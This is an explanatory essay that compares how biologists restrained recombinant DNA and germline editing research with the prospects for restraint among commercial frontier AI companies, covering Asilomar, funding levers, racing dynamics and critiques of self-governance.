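# Scientific self-governance in biology and commercial AI research: does AI lack the means by which biologists restrained themselves?

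## How a scientific field restrains its own members

Scientific self-governance means that researchers in a field set and enforce limits on their own work without a law requiring them to. The standard examples come from biology. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on some experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists have also mostly refrained from making heritable edits to human genes. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also fear that their own work could do great harm, but companies, not universities, now do the most advanced research. Whether AI has an equivalent form of restraint depends on what held the biologists back and whom the same means can influence.

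Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher makes by joining pieces from different organisms, usually to copy them inside bacteria. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has issued safety rules for this work, called the NIH Guidelines, since 1976. The current version defines recombinant molecules as ones that are made by joining nucleic acids and that can replicate in a living cell (NIH, 2024). This ability to replicate alarmed some biologists early on. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and they feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers.

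Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change, unlike an edit to a patient's blood cells. The best-known breach of restraint in this field led to the birth of edited children in China in 2018.

Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general AI models of the day, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Investors and customers, rather than research grants, fund the chips, data centers and electricity used for training.

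### The inevitability argument

The comparison with biology matters because AI developers often justify pressing on by saying the technology is inevitable. They argue that one party's caution does not make anyone safer, because others will build the technology anyway. Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, an essay against this argument, reports that the version inside AI labs is that if they don't build it, someone else will, and less responsibly. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist at UMass Boston calls the argument misleading, a recent version of the old belief that nobody can stop an innovation once work on it has begun.

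Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes the Claude models, describes a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An earlier version committed the company to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it aims to follow where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

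The argument assumes that somebody else is able and willing to do the work, and that one party's decision to hold back makes no difference to what the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The paper disputes this picture, in part because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, the two decisions are linked, and the second assumption is in doubt.

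Self-governance is a way to create such links. Biologists in 1974 also had rivals, and any of them could have reasoned that a competitor would do the experiment. If they refrained because their field had some influence over its members, their example counts against the inevitability argument only for fields with similar influence.

### Four levers

A field can act on its members through public statements, journal norms, funder rules and loss of standing among peers.

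Any scientist can make a public statement, but it influences colleagues only if they respect the signers. The signers name a kind of work, give their reasons and ask others to put it off until a stated condition is met. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how, in the letter behind the 1974 moratorium, the biochemist Paul Berg and a small committee named two types of experiment and asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring both until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Signers lose time and may lose a discovery to someone who does not wait. Ignoring the statement carries no direct penalty, but the request is public, so colleagues, editors and funders can recognise a breach. A statement does not restrain researchers who dispute the hazard or do not care what the signers think, nor does it restrain work that nobody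 else knows about.

Journal norms are the conditions that editors, reviewers and conference organisers set for publishing work. They influence scientists because scientists want credit for being first to a discovery. Fredrickson, who directed NIH in the 1970s, called priority of discovery "the paramount personal reward of scientific research", and a scientist can secure it only with a full report that others can check. An author whom every respected journal turns away loses much of the reward for the work. But journals refuse a paper only after the experiment is over and any accident has already happened, and a single willing journal can publish what all the others refused. Refusal also has little effect on a researcher who wants a product rather than a paper. Even a strict government policy may leave publication decisions to editors. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk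 Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, but says only that editors "could consider" a stricter review before publication.

A funder rule is a condition attached to research money, and the funder enforces it by withholding the money. Under the NIH Guidelines, an institution that takes any NIH support for recombinant research must ensure that all such research it conducts or sponsors complies, whoever pays for it. Florida Atlantic University's *Federal Regulations*, a page for its researchers, explains that a single project with NIH support makes the rules binding on all the others. If one project breaks the rules, NIH may suspend, limit or end funding for other recombinant research at the same institution, or require prior approval of every such project there. A careless laboratory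 therefore puts its neighbours' grants at risk, which gives the neighbours and the university a reason to watch it.

A funder's rules bind only those who take its money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that US federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except under the laws on listed pathogens and toxins. Institutions not subject to the NIH Guidelines may still follow them voluntarily, and the guidelines have a part on voluntary compliance that includes protections for proprietary data.

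Every scientist has a little power over a colleague's standing. Scientists depend on one another for invitations, references, collaborators and materials, and can withhold these from someone they think reckless. Fredrickson thought that the most effective self-monitoring happened at a field's regular meetings, where specialists review one another's recent work. But scientists can also use their standing against caution. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then director of a leading laboratory, listed ways to force Lewis to share them. Lewis supplied samples the next month while pressing NIH to require such agreements, and NIH eventually adopted the precautions. Peers have little power over someone whose income and esteem come from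 an employer, and not much more in a divided field, where the offender keeps influential friends.

### Between self-governance and law

Self-governance binds only people who want something the field controls, whereas a statute binds everyone in its territory and the state enforces it with fines, injunctions or prison. Statements, journal norms and peer standing are clearly tools of self-governance. So are safety conditions on a charity's grants, if scientists in the field set them. The same conditions on a government agency's grants are harder to classify.

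NIH could not fine a laboratory for breaking the Guidelines, and a laboratory at an institution without NIH money for recombinant DNA work could ignore them. But NIH is a government agency, and in the 1970s it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so most university biologists would have had to leave the field if they declined its money. The content of the rules, however, came largely from scientists. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, molecular biologists settled how to resume the paused work. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

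Legislators proposed controls during that decade, but none became law. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the result as a scientific community regulating itself, and attributes this to scientists' sense of professional obligation, their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees, and NIH's power to withhold support. That last power belonged to the government, so whether AI researchers could do what biologists did depends partly on who would fill NIH's role.

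Later American rules are still conditions of funding, but they have moved closer to law. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research requires institutions to certify their funding applications under penalty of law, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. According to a footnote in the policy, however, stopping such research at every US entity would require a new statute. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, though the policy implies that failure to do so may count against them if they later apply for funding. In August 2026, fifty years after the first version of the Guidelines, NIH (2026) proposed a successor that would extend to unmodified disease agents, toxins and prions. It would also be a term and condition of award.

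### When holding back pays

A simple model shows why the same lever can stop one party and leave another unmoved. Let *p* be the chance that a group suffers a sanction if it goes ahead, *s* the loss if it does, and *b* the gain from going ahead. The group holds back when

*p* × *s* > *b*.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, which grew out of Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) and treats a breach as a choice people make when it benefits them more than the alternatives.

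In an example with invented numbers, a grant-funded laboratory would gain $1 million in later grants and posts (*b*) by being first with a forbidden experiment. If its funder found out, it would lose $1 million a year for five years, or $5 million in total (*s*). If the chance of a sanction (*p*) is one in two, the expected loss, *p* × *s*, is $2.5 million. That is well above *b*, so the laboratory holds back. It would go ahead only if *p* fell below 20%, which is hard to arrange because the laboratory has to publish to get the grants and posts, and publishing reveals the breach.

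Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would bring in $2 billion by releasing a stronger model ahead of its rivals. It has no grants to lose and does not need a journal. The four levers would cost it some employees and customers, worth $200 million. At the same one-in-two chance of detection, *p* × *s* is $100 million, a twentieth of *b*. Certain detection would only double that figure, so better monitoring alone cannot stop this company. Stopping it requires raising *s*, for example with heavy legal penalties, or lowering *b*, for example with an agreement that holds its rivals back at the same time.

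*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a White House accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

The inequality leaves out conscience. A scientist who thinks an experiment is wrong may hold back even when *p* is zero, and biology's self-regulation rested partly on professional obligation. The inequality also accounts for the harm scientists do to themselves only if *b* is net of that harm. Gan, an economist, points out that each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates, so self-interest only partly corrects the calculation.

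### Few parties or many

Where one breach is enough to do the harm or start a rush, the number of parties matters as well as the temptation each one faces. Suppose that each group independently breaks ranks with a probability of 2%, another invented figure. The chance that all *n* groups hold is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one breaks ranks is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This comes to about 10% for 5 groups, passes 50% at 35 groups, and reaches about 87% for 100. For 100 groups to be as safe as 5, each would have to lower its own probability from 2% to about 0.1%.

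*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers agents who each decide alone whether to take a step that affects everyone. Even if they all care only about the common good, the step is taken more often than is best, because the agent who most overrates its benefits is free to act.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that groups act independently. Real groups read the same statements and watch one another. A respected appeal can lower every group's probability of a breach at once, and a first breach can raise the probability for all the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of the second effect. Participants in a simulated race based their choices on the opponent's previous move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Because the setting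 was idealised, the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in real companies.

Rivals who respond to one another can also restrain one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms, with no regulator, that each choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that danger is low, they race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing development) are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. When it is high, only pacing is stable. But restraint is harder if a firm can hide its capabilities until release, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

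This counts against the absolute form of the inevitability argument. Gan's model does too, though it is less reassuring. In the model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals slow part of the way to that pace. This improves safety somewhat, but much less than a common rule would, and Gan warns that a different prize structure could change how rivals respond. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, though overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

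Concentration may therefore make restraint easier in AI, where only a handful of companies would have to agree and each can track what the others release. But having few companies helps little if each is strongly tempted to break the agreement. If five companies each had a one-in-three chance of breaking it, the probability of at least one breach would be 87%, the same as for 100 laboratories with a 2% chance each.

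## The main views on whether AI lacks biology's means of restraint

People who compare AI with biology disagree about what AI lacks, partly because they disagree about what restrained the biologists. Luis Campos, a historian of science, was the chief planner of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he opened it with three competing accounts of the 1975 conference, as a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of good science, or an elite's attempt to escape oversight.

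Some people believe that biologists restrained themselves and that AI researchers cannot. Others attribute biologists' restraint to grant money and the threat of legislation. On this view, AI mainly lacks law, which a legislature can supply. A more hopeful group thinks AI has restraints of its own, such as the small number of companies at the frontier. Some critics do not want AI to copy biology at all, because self-governance excludes the public.

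### "Too late" once companies dominate

Paul Berg led the committee behind the 1974 moratorium. Looking back on it in *Nature* in 2008, he wrote that the best response to worries about a new technology was for scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree with the public, as early as possible, on how to regulate it. He warned that once corporate scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late" (quoted in Blue and Hogan, 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*).

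Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* applied Berg's essay to AI in 2023. Berg wrote that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s could get together and voice their opinions because they worked in public institutions. The article contrasted them with AI scientists, most of whom work for private companies, where secrecy comes naturally. OpenAI, for example, had withheld details of how it trained its GPT-4 model, citing competition as well as safety.

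Researchers' employment affects what they can commit to by signing a pledge. A university biologist who promised in 1974 to put off an experiment was usually the person who would have done it. An engineer at an AI company can sign a similar promise, but the employer decides what to train.

Berg's warning was about who dominates a field when people settle on rules, and he expected regulation, not scientists managing alone. Blue and Hogan go further, taking it to mean that scientific self-governance fails wherever industry interests are at play. But a few commercial organisations had already joined the discussions by the time of Asilomar, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. A follow-up meeting in 2000 gives Blue and Hogan better support. Many of the original organisers attended,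 and the participants concluded that powerful commercial forces in genomics had undermined the legitimacy of self-governance.

Josh Thorsteinson, who has written about running AI safety groups at universities, gave five reasons in an online comment for doubting that a voluntary moratorium on AI would work:

- Molecular biologists in 1975 were few and mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and live all over the world.
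- The pause did not stop the Soviet Union from splicing DNA in its secret biological weapons programme.
- The pause lasted about seven months, and the scientists expected to resume work after Asilomar. A useful AI pause would be much longer, probably with no end date.
- AI developers ignored a call for a six-month pause in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.
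- The incentives to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, are far greater than those for recombinant DNA research.

These reasons are not equally strong. The Soviet programme shows a limit on what the biologists achieved more than a difference between the two fields, because their appeal did not bind a state that worked in secret. It partly supports the inevitability argument, since somebody did go ahead. But the Western pause was also meant to prevent accidents in Western laboratories, and Soviet work did not defeat that purpose.

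The point about size depends on which researchers are counted. A pause has to hold only among the groups able to do the dangerous work, and most AI researchers cannot train a frontier model. Recombinant DNA research may have been harder to pause for this reason. Berg told Grace that about a year after the first experiments, a student in Berg's laboratory found an enzyme that made the process easy. All the reagents were on sale, and the work required no special skill.

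The length of the pause is the strongest item on the list. A scientist who waits seven months, along with every competitor, gives up little, so even weak social pressure can outweigh the gain from cheating. That gain grows as a halt drags on with no known end. But a short pause on DNA research that required little sacrifice does not show that biologists had the means to sustain the long and demanding halt that people now want from AI companies. Restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted longer, though many countries also ban it by law.

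The 2023 letter may have failed more because of the kind of appeal it was than because of anything particular to AI. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a blog essay, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of language between commissives, such as promises, in which speakers bind themselves to do something, and directives, such as requests, in which they try to get somebody else to do it. The essay classes the 1975 conference statement as a commissive and argues that NIH was able to turn it into official guidelines because it already contained a commitment. The 2023 letter was mostly a directive. More than 30,000 people signed it, but hardly any of them had a training run to cancel. An appeal in which the heads of frontier AI companies bound themselves would be a closer equivalent of the 1974 letter, and the failure of FLI's request is weak evidence about how such an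 appeal would fare.

### How close the comparison was in 2015

Grace investigated whether efforts to prepare for AI risk were unrealistically ambitious. She picked six features that made those efforts look unlikely to succeed, then checked whether the biologists' efforts had shared them.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AI risk as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New organisms, but mostly familiar kinds of harm | Greater: outcomes such as government by non-humans |
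| Concern among leading scientists | Widespread, though some Nobel laureates dissented | More mixed; AI researchers rarely led the action |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative reasoning across several disciplines | Much the same |
| Specificity of the response | Mostly useless if the risk was unreal, except for better laboratory safety | Some work useful anyway, some not |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Small, since nobody can recall a released pathogen | Also small |
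| Lead time | Experiments already on the agenda | Action fifteen years or more ahead of the danger |

Grace judged the cases similar in most respects but found two clear contrasts, in scientific concern and in lead time, both of which have since faded. In 2023 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He, fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2026 American public radio was comparing AI researchers with biologists because some leaders of the AI race were calling for a slowdown for safety's sake, according to KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). People no longer treat the danger as fifteen years off. By Grace's criteria, AI resembles recombinant DNA more closely now than when she wrote.

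None of the six criteria concerns who employs the researchers or who can punish them. Grace covered this separately in a list of factors that participants and observers thought had mattered, including funders' cooperation, fear of legal liability and legislation, the field's small size and the low level of commercial involvement at the start. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspected that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today because fields are bigger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger. AI looks worse placed than biology was on these points.

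Yet Grace also concluded that informal social mechanisms played an overwhelming part in the pause. Nobody enforced the moratorium, but she reports that everyone observed it. Companies later followed the NIH Guidelines, although they were not bound by them. Grace attributes this in one place to social pressure, and in another to strong incentives and bigger safety budgets than universities had. Much of her evidence comes from the recollections of Berg and David Baltimore, who organised the conference and had reason to remember it favourably. Her claim that everyone observed the moratorium also cannot be true of the Soviet weapons programme.

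Grace was unsure how far the same scientists would have gone if the danger had looked worse. Some objected on principle to any constraint on science, and many wanted to get back to their experiments. They also tended to see risk in other people's work and not in their own. Robert Pollack, the biologist whose complaint led Berg to shelve an early experiment, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so nobody learned whether the field could have given up a large part of its research.

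### The argument as premises

The claim that biology could restrain itself and AI cannot is easier to test when its steps are separate:

1. Biologists held back from dangerous work that they were able to do.
2. They would not have held back without self-governance.
3. Their self-governance depended on certain conditions: most worked in public institutions, belonged to a small community and relied on the same funders and journals.
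4. Frontier AI lacks those conditions.
5. Nothing else can take the place of self-governance in AI.

Therefore AI developers will not hold back from dangerous work.

Lists of differences between the fields, such as Thorsteinson's, support the fourth premise. The second and fifth premises receive less attention, but the conclusion does not follow without them. If we knew only that biologists governed themselves and held back, and that AI developers do not govern themselves, we could not infer whether AI developers will hold back. Something other than self-governance might have caused the biologists' restraint.

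The second premise is therefore a claim about what would have happened without self-governance, and it fails if the restraint had two causes, each sufficient on its own. A university biologist who ignored the safety rules in 1977 risked both the contempt of colleagues and the loss of NIH money. If either risk alone would have deterred the biologist, neither was necessary. Since nobody enforced the moratorium, it suggests that self-governance was sufficient for a short pause, but it does not show that self-governance was necessary for restraint in general.

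It is easier to defend the more modest premise that self-governance may have been necessary to start the restraint in biology, even if grant conditions could have maintained it. Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA without having been asked to look for hazards, and outsiders could hardly have acted on a danger they had not heard of. But this does little for the pessimistic case about AI, because AI's dangers are already public knowledge and the field needs a way to maintain restraint.

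Even if self-governance was indispensable in biology, the fifth premise also requires that no alternative would work for AI, which is a strong claim. Drug companies test medicines before selling them because regulators require it, and this doesn't depend on pharmacologists policing one another. The claim could still be true of AI if the technology moved too fast for legislatures to keep up, or crossed borders too easily for any one of them to control. But supporting it would take evidence about law, chips and competition between states, which the history of Asilomar can't provide.

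Without the fifth premise, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that AI cannot rely on self-governance alone. Berg could have accepted this, since his essay in *Nature* was about how to regulate. The weaker conclusion does not support the inevitability argument, which holds only if every form of restraint fails.

### Money, lawyers and the threat of legislation

Those who credit outside power dispute the premise that biologists restrained themselves. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which introduces a *Nature* article about the meeting, says in its headline that money and politics "played an even bigger role" than the scientists' coming together.

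Participants' recollections lend this some support. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less informed and less sympathetic people would. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor, spoke about what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed anyone. Grace reports that the talk frightened its listeners and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. She also cites the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who suspected that the organisers kept one group's dissent from appearing at length beside the main recommendations because open disagreement might have led others to take control.

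Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, draws on a harsher account, in which "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar". In this account, the scientists gave something up because looking selfish would have brought strict outside regulation.

The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut doubts the heroic story for another reason. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) locates Asilomar's legacy in the approach to self-regulation it crystallised rather than the specific rules it developed. The meeting became a "near-mythic" precedent for scientists who wanted to govern themselves. If so, its fame is poor evidence of how much self-governance achieved.

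Heritable genome editing is a clearer example of state power. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, hopes for a framework that scientists respect and a culture of responsible use. But in the Berggruen Institute's *The humility of bioscientists*, she also says that the Chinese government shut down the laboratory of the scientist behind the 2018 births of gene-edited babies, cancelled his funding and jailed him. His colleagues could not have done any of this themselves, though their disapproval may have influenced the officials who did.

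If outside power restrained the biologists, industry control of AI is less of an obstacle than Berg feared, because a statute would bind companies too. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the main reason governments give for not passing one, which is that a country must shed safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that a lead gained by cutting corners will last, that rules slow innovation badly, and that being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and the second by pointing out that environmental standards did not kill the car industry.

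A supporter of racing can use the first of these figures to argue the opposite, since a country that slows down alone will soon lose its lead if its rival is only months behind. Abiri shows that cutting corners gives no lasting advantage, which weakens the case for deregulating, but he does not show that unilateral regulation is free of risk.

A deeper difficulty in applying this view to AI is that none of the controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law, so the biologists were influenced by the prospect of legislation, together with NIH's money. The prospect of legislation restrains people only while they believe in it, and a government that tells companies to hurry gives them little reason to. This view is correct that AI lacks law and that legislators can pass it, but it doesn't establish whether they will.

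The dispute is also partly about what counts as self-regulation. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, cite the first version of the NIH Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. People who emphasise outside power cite the same document. Scientists largely wrote the rules and NIH enforced them, so each side is describing half of a joint arrangement. AI companies already write safety rules, but they lack an outside body that enforces them as NIH did.

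### What AI has that biology lacked

Those who hold the more hopeful view accept that AI lacks biology's conditions but dispute the fifth premise. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* argues more generally that a narrow view of the subject overlooks the many ways to steer a technology besides top-down rules, many of which involve some self-governance.

The most distinctive means of restraining AI is control over computing hardware. Anyone can copy code and data once they exist, but training and running a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The *E. coli* and reagents used in biology offered no comparable point of control. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation, then identifies computing power as the "natural enforcement point" for controlling access to AI systems that do research.

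*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, relies on the same bottleneck. It argues that monitoring chips is feasible largely because making advanced ones is so complex and centralised. It also takes Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on their research, particularly when they face new threats they are unsure they can contain. It suggests offering good pay to scientists who need more persuasion, citing Project Overcast, under which the United States recruited German scientists after the Second World War. The proposal concedes that AI development might shift to methods other than today's machine learning, and chips might then be a less effective means of control.

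Chip controls are a substitute for self-governance rather than a form of it, because governments and chip makers operate them and AI researchers mostly do not. Anyone who relies on them has moved closer to the view that AI needs law.

Two other possible means of restraint are closer to what the biologists had. One is the small number of frontier AI companies, several of whose leaders say they would like to slow down. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain 2026) describes their predicament as a collective action problem. On a hopeful reading, these leaders are offering to slow down if the others do, and a coordinated pause would meet that condition. A pause among so few companies would at least be easier to negotiate, if competition law allowed it. But leaders give up nothing by making such an offer while the condition remains unmet, so their statements alone are weak evidence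 that they would slow down.

Staff are another possible source of restraint. Frontier companies depend on skilled researchers, who can refuse an assignment, protest in public or leave for a rival. Green cites Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after employees raised ethical concerns. He also reports that several years later the company was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts. He considers such successes unusual, since executives can keep engineers from seeing the full scope of a project, and those who protest more often resign or lose their jobs than change the company's course. Frontier AI researchers may be harder to replace than the engineers in Green's account, which covers the technology industry in general, but their leverage still depends on many of them acting together.

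All such arrangements also face the problem of verifying what companies report. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing the use of AI models after training and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Only one of its twenty ratings for self-regulation marks a mechanism as a real lever, and three mark a mechanism as blocked. Those three mechanisms need a trusted third party to certify a company's reports, which the companies under scrutiny cannot do themselves. The low score is partly due to how the paper defines self-regulation, since it excludes consortia with independent auditors or accredited laboratories and concedes that these could do better. AI companies might therefore be able to restrain one another if they first gave an outsider the power to inspect them.

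### Insiders who define the problem

Critics of self-governance first ask who decides what needs restraining. Hurlbut, as Blue and Hogan summarise him, argues that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong. In his view, a technology should follow from a collective idea of the public good, but Asilomar left the technology's direction to people who stood to gain from developing it. The public was expected to learn what the experts had concluded and defer to them.

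The conference's agenda supports this criticism. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would leave out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Krimsky objected that the participants had considered only experiments they were interested in doing, and had ignored commercial uses and other possible misuse. Outsiders had asked for a broader discussion. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that Kenneth Quade, of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg shortly before the conference. Quade wanted answers, and recalled that scientists themselves had urged the public to begin discussing the moral, legal and political implications of genetic engineering.

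Berg and Baltimore, who helped organise the Asilomar conference, defended its narrow agenda. They told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions, which scientists could settle. They did not think the format would suit a dispute about values, such as the one over stem cells. Few people would call the future of AI a purely technical question, so their reasoning implies that Asilomar is a poor model for dealing with much of what worries people about AI.

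Blue and Hogan think AI has already copied the faults of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. In 2017 FLI held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In their account, publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, whereas wealthy people and institutions with a financial stake in AI coordinated the later one. Prominent critics of the industry and the groups most harmed by existing systems were absent. The principles, they argue, drew attention towards speculative future dangers and away from present ones such as surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of corporate power. That distinction was easier to draw in 2024 than it is now that industry leaders want to slow down for safety's sake, but the objection to who attended does not depend on it.

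Green makes a related charge about technology ethics as a whole, which he calls toothless because company ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects and professional societies cannot meaningfully punish members who break their codes. Firms can then use the language of ethics to fend off regulation, a practice known as ethics-washing. Green cites the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, four of them ethicists. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had the task of drafting red lines that AI should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed. Green likens their removal to the exclusion of controversial topics at Asilomar.

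*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same circularity in the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. The companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. Under such commitments, nobody outside a company can compel it to change, delay or withdraw a model.

These critics have a strong case about legitimacy, but including more people does not guarantee more restraint, as the 2025 Asilomar meeting showed. It brought together 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organisations, and ended with 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public welcomes the openness about disagreement but points out that nobody who signed an entreaty promised to do anything, so regulators had no commitment to turn into rules.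 The narrower group that met in 1975 did agree to limits on its own work. Comparing two meetings cannot show that breadth caused the difference, since the later one also covered far more topics.

Insiders did not keep the process entirely closed, either. *Governing with public engagement* credits the guidelines and advisory committees that grew out of Asilomar with setting a precedent for public review of new uses in humans. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut accepts that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but finds that it has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". He and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology policy, have proposed a global observatory for gene editing that would bring in a wider range of views. Blue and Hogan fear that consultation can become an end in itself, so they also want other measures, including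 stronger means of halting harmful applications of AI. On that point they agree with those who think AI needs law.

### Questions of fact that divide the views

Some of this disagreement is about values, especially how much the public should decide. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

- Would biologists have held back without NIH's money and the fear of legislation? The months before NIH adopted any rules are one test, and laboratories outside its reach are another.
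- Did their restraint last once companies had money at stake? Berg's warning implies that it should have weakened. Grace's report that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily suggests otherwise, unless caution happened to be cheap.
- How much did biologists give up, and for how long? If they gave up little, AI companies may lack nothing that biology ever had.
- Do AI researchers agree on a kind of work to forgo? The 1974 letter named particular experiments. A general wish for caution gives colleagues nothing to enforce.
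- Can employees, journals or funders make a frontier AI company lose more by going ahead than it gains?
- Can a few rival companies verify one another's restraint, and may they legally agree to it?
- Will governments pass and enforce limits on AI while they fear falling behind other countries?
- When outsiders help set the agenda, do they bring neglected dangers under control, or does the group lose its ability to commit to anything?

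## What held back recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

When biologists first gave up a recombinant DNA experiment, no rule required them to. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, was intrigued by the possibility that *E. coli* would copy the virus's DNA. In June she discussed the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, where Pollack was teaching. On 28 June Pollack telephoned Berg and objected to putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut.

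Berg could have ignored the call, but he asked other colleagues what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the step involving *E. coli*. According to Fredrickson, the postponement became indefinite the following spring when a co-worker left. The only pressure on Berg was the opinion of his peers, which was enough because he respected them and could not be certain that his staff were safe.

Fear for their standing also kept some scientists quiet. In the same month, Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science* arguing that researchers in this field should give up part of their right to follow their curiosity wherever it led. They never sent it because they feared that Watson, who directed their laboratory, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

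### From private doubts to a public letter

Scientists in other laboratories were worried too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the story, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented this work and about eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards of genetic engineering. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier, less famous meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses in general. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they worked with caused cancer in people. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

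By then the technique had become much easier. Mertz had found that EcoRI, an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosomes. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*.

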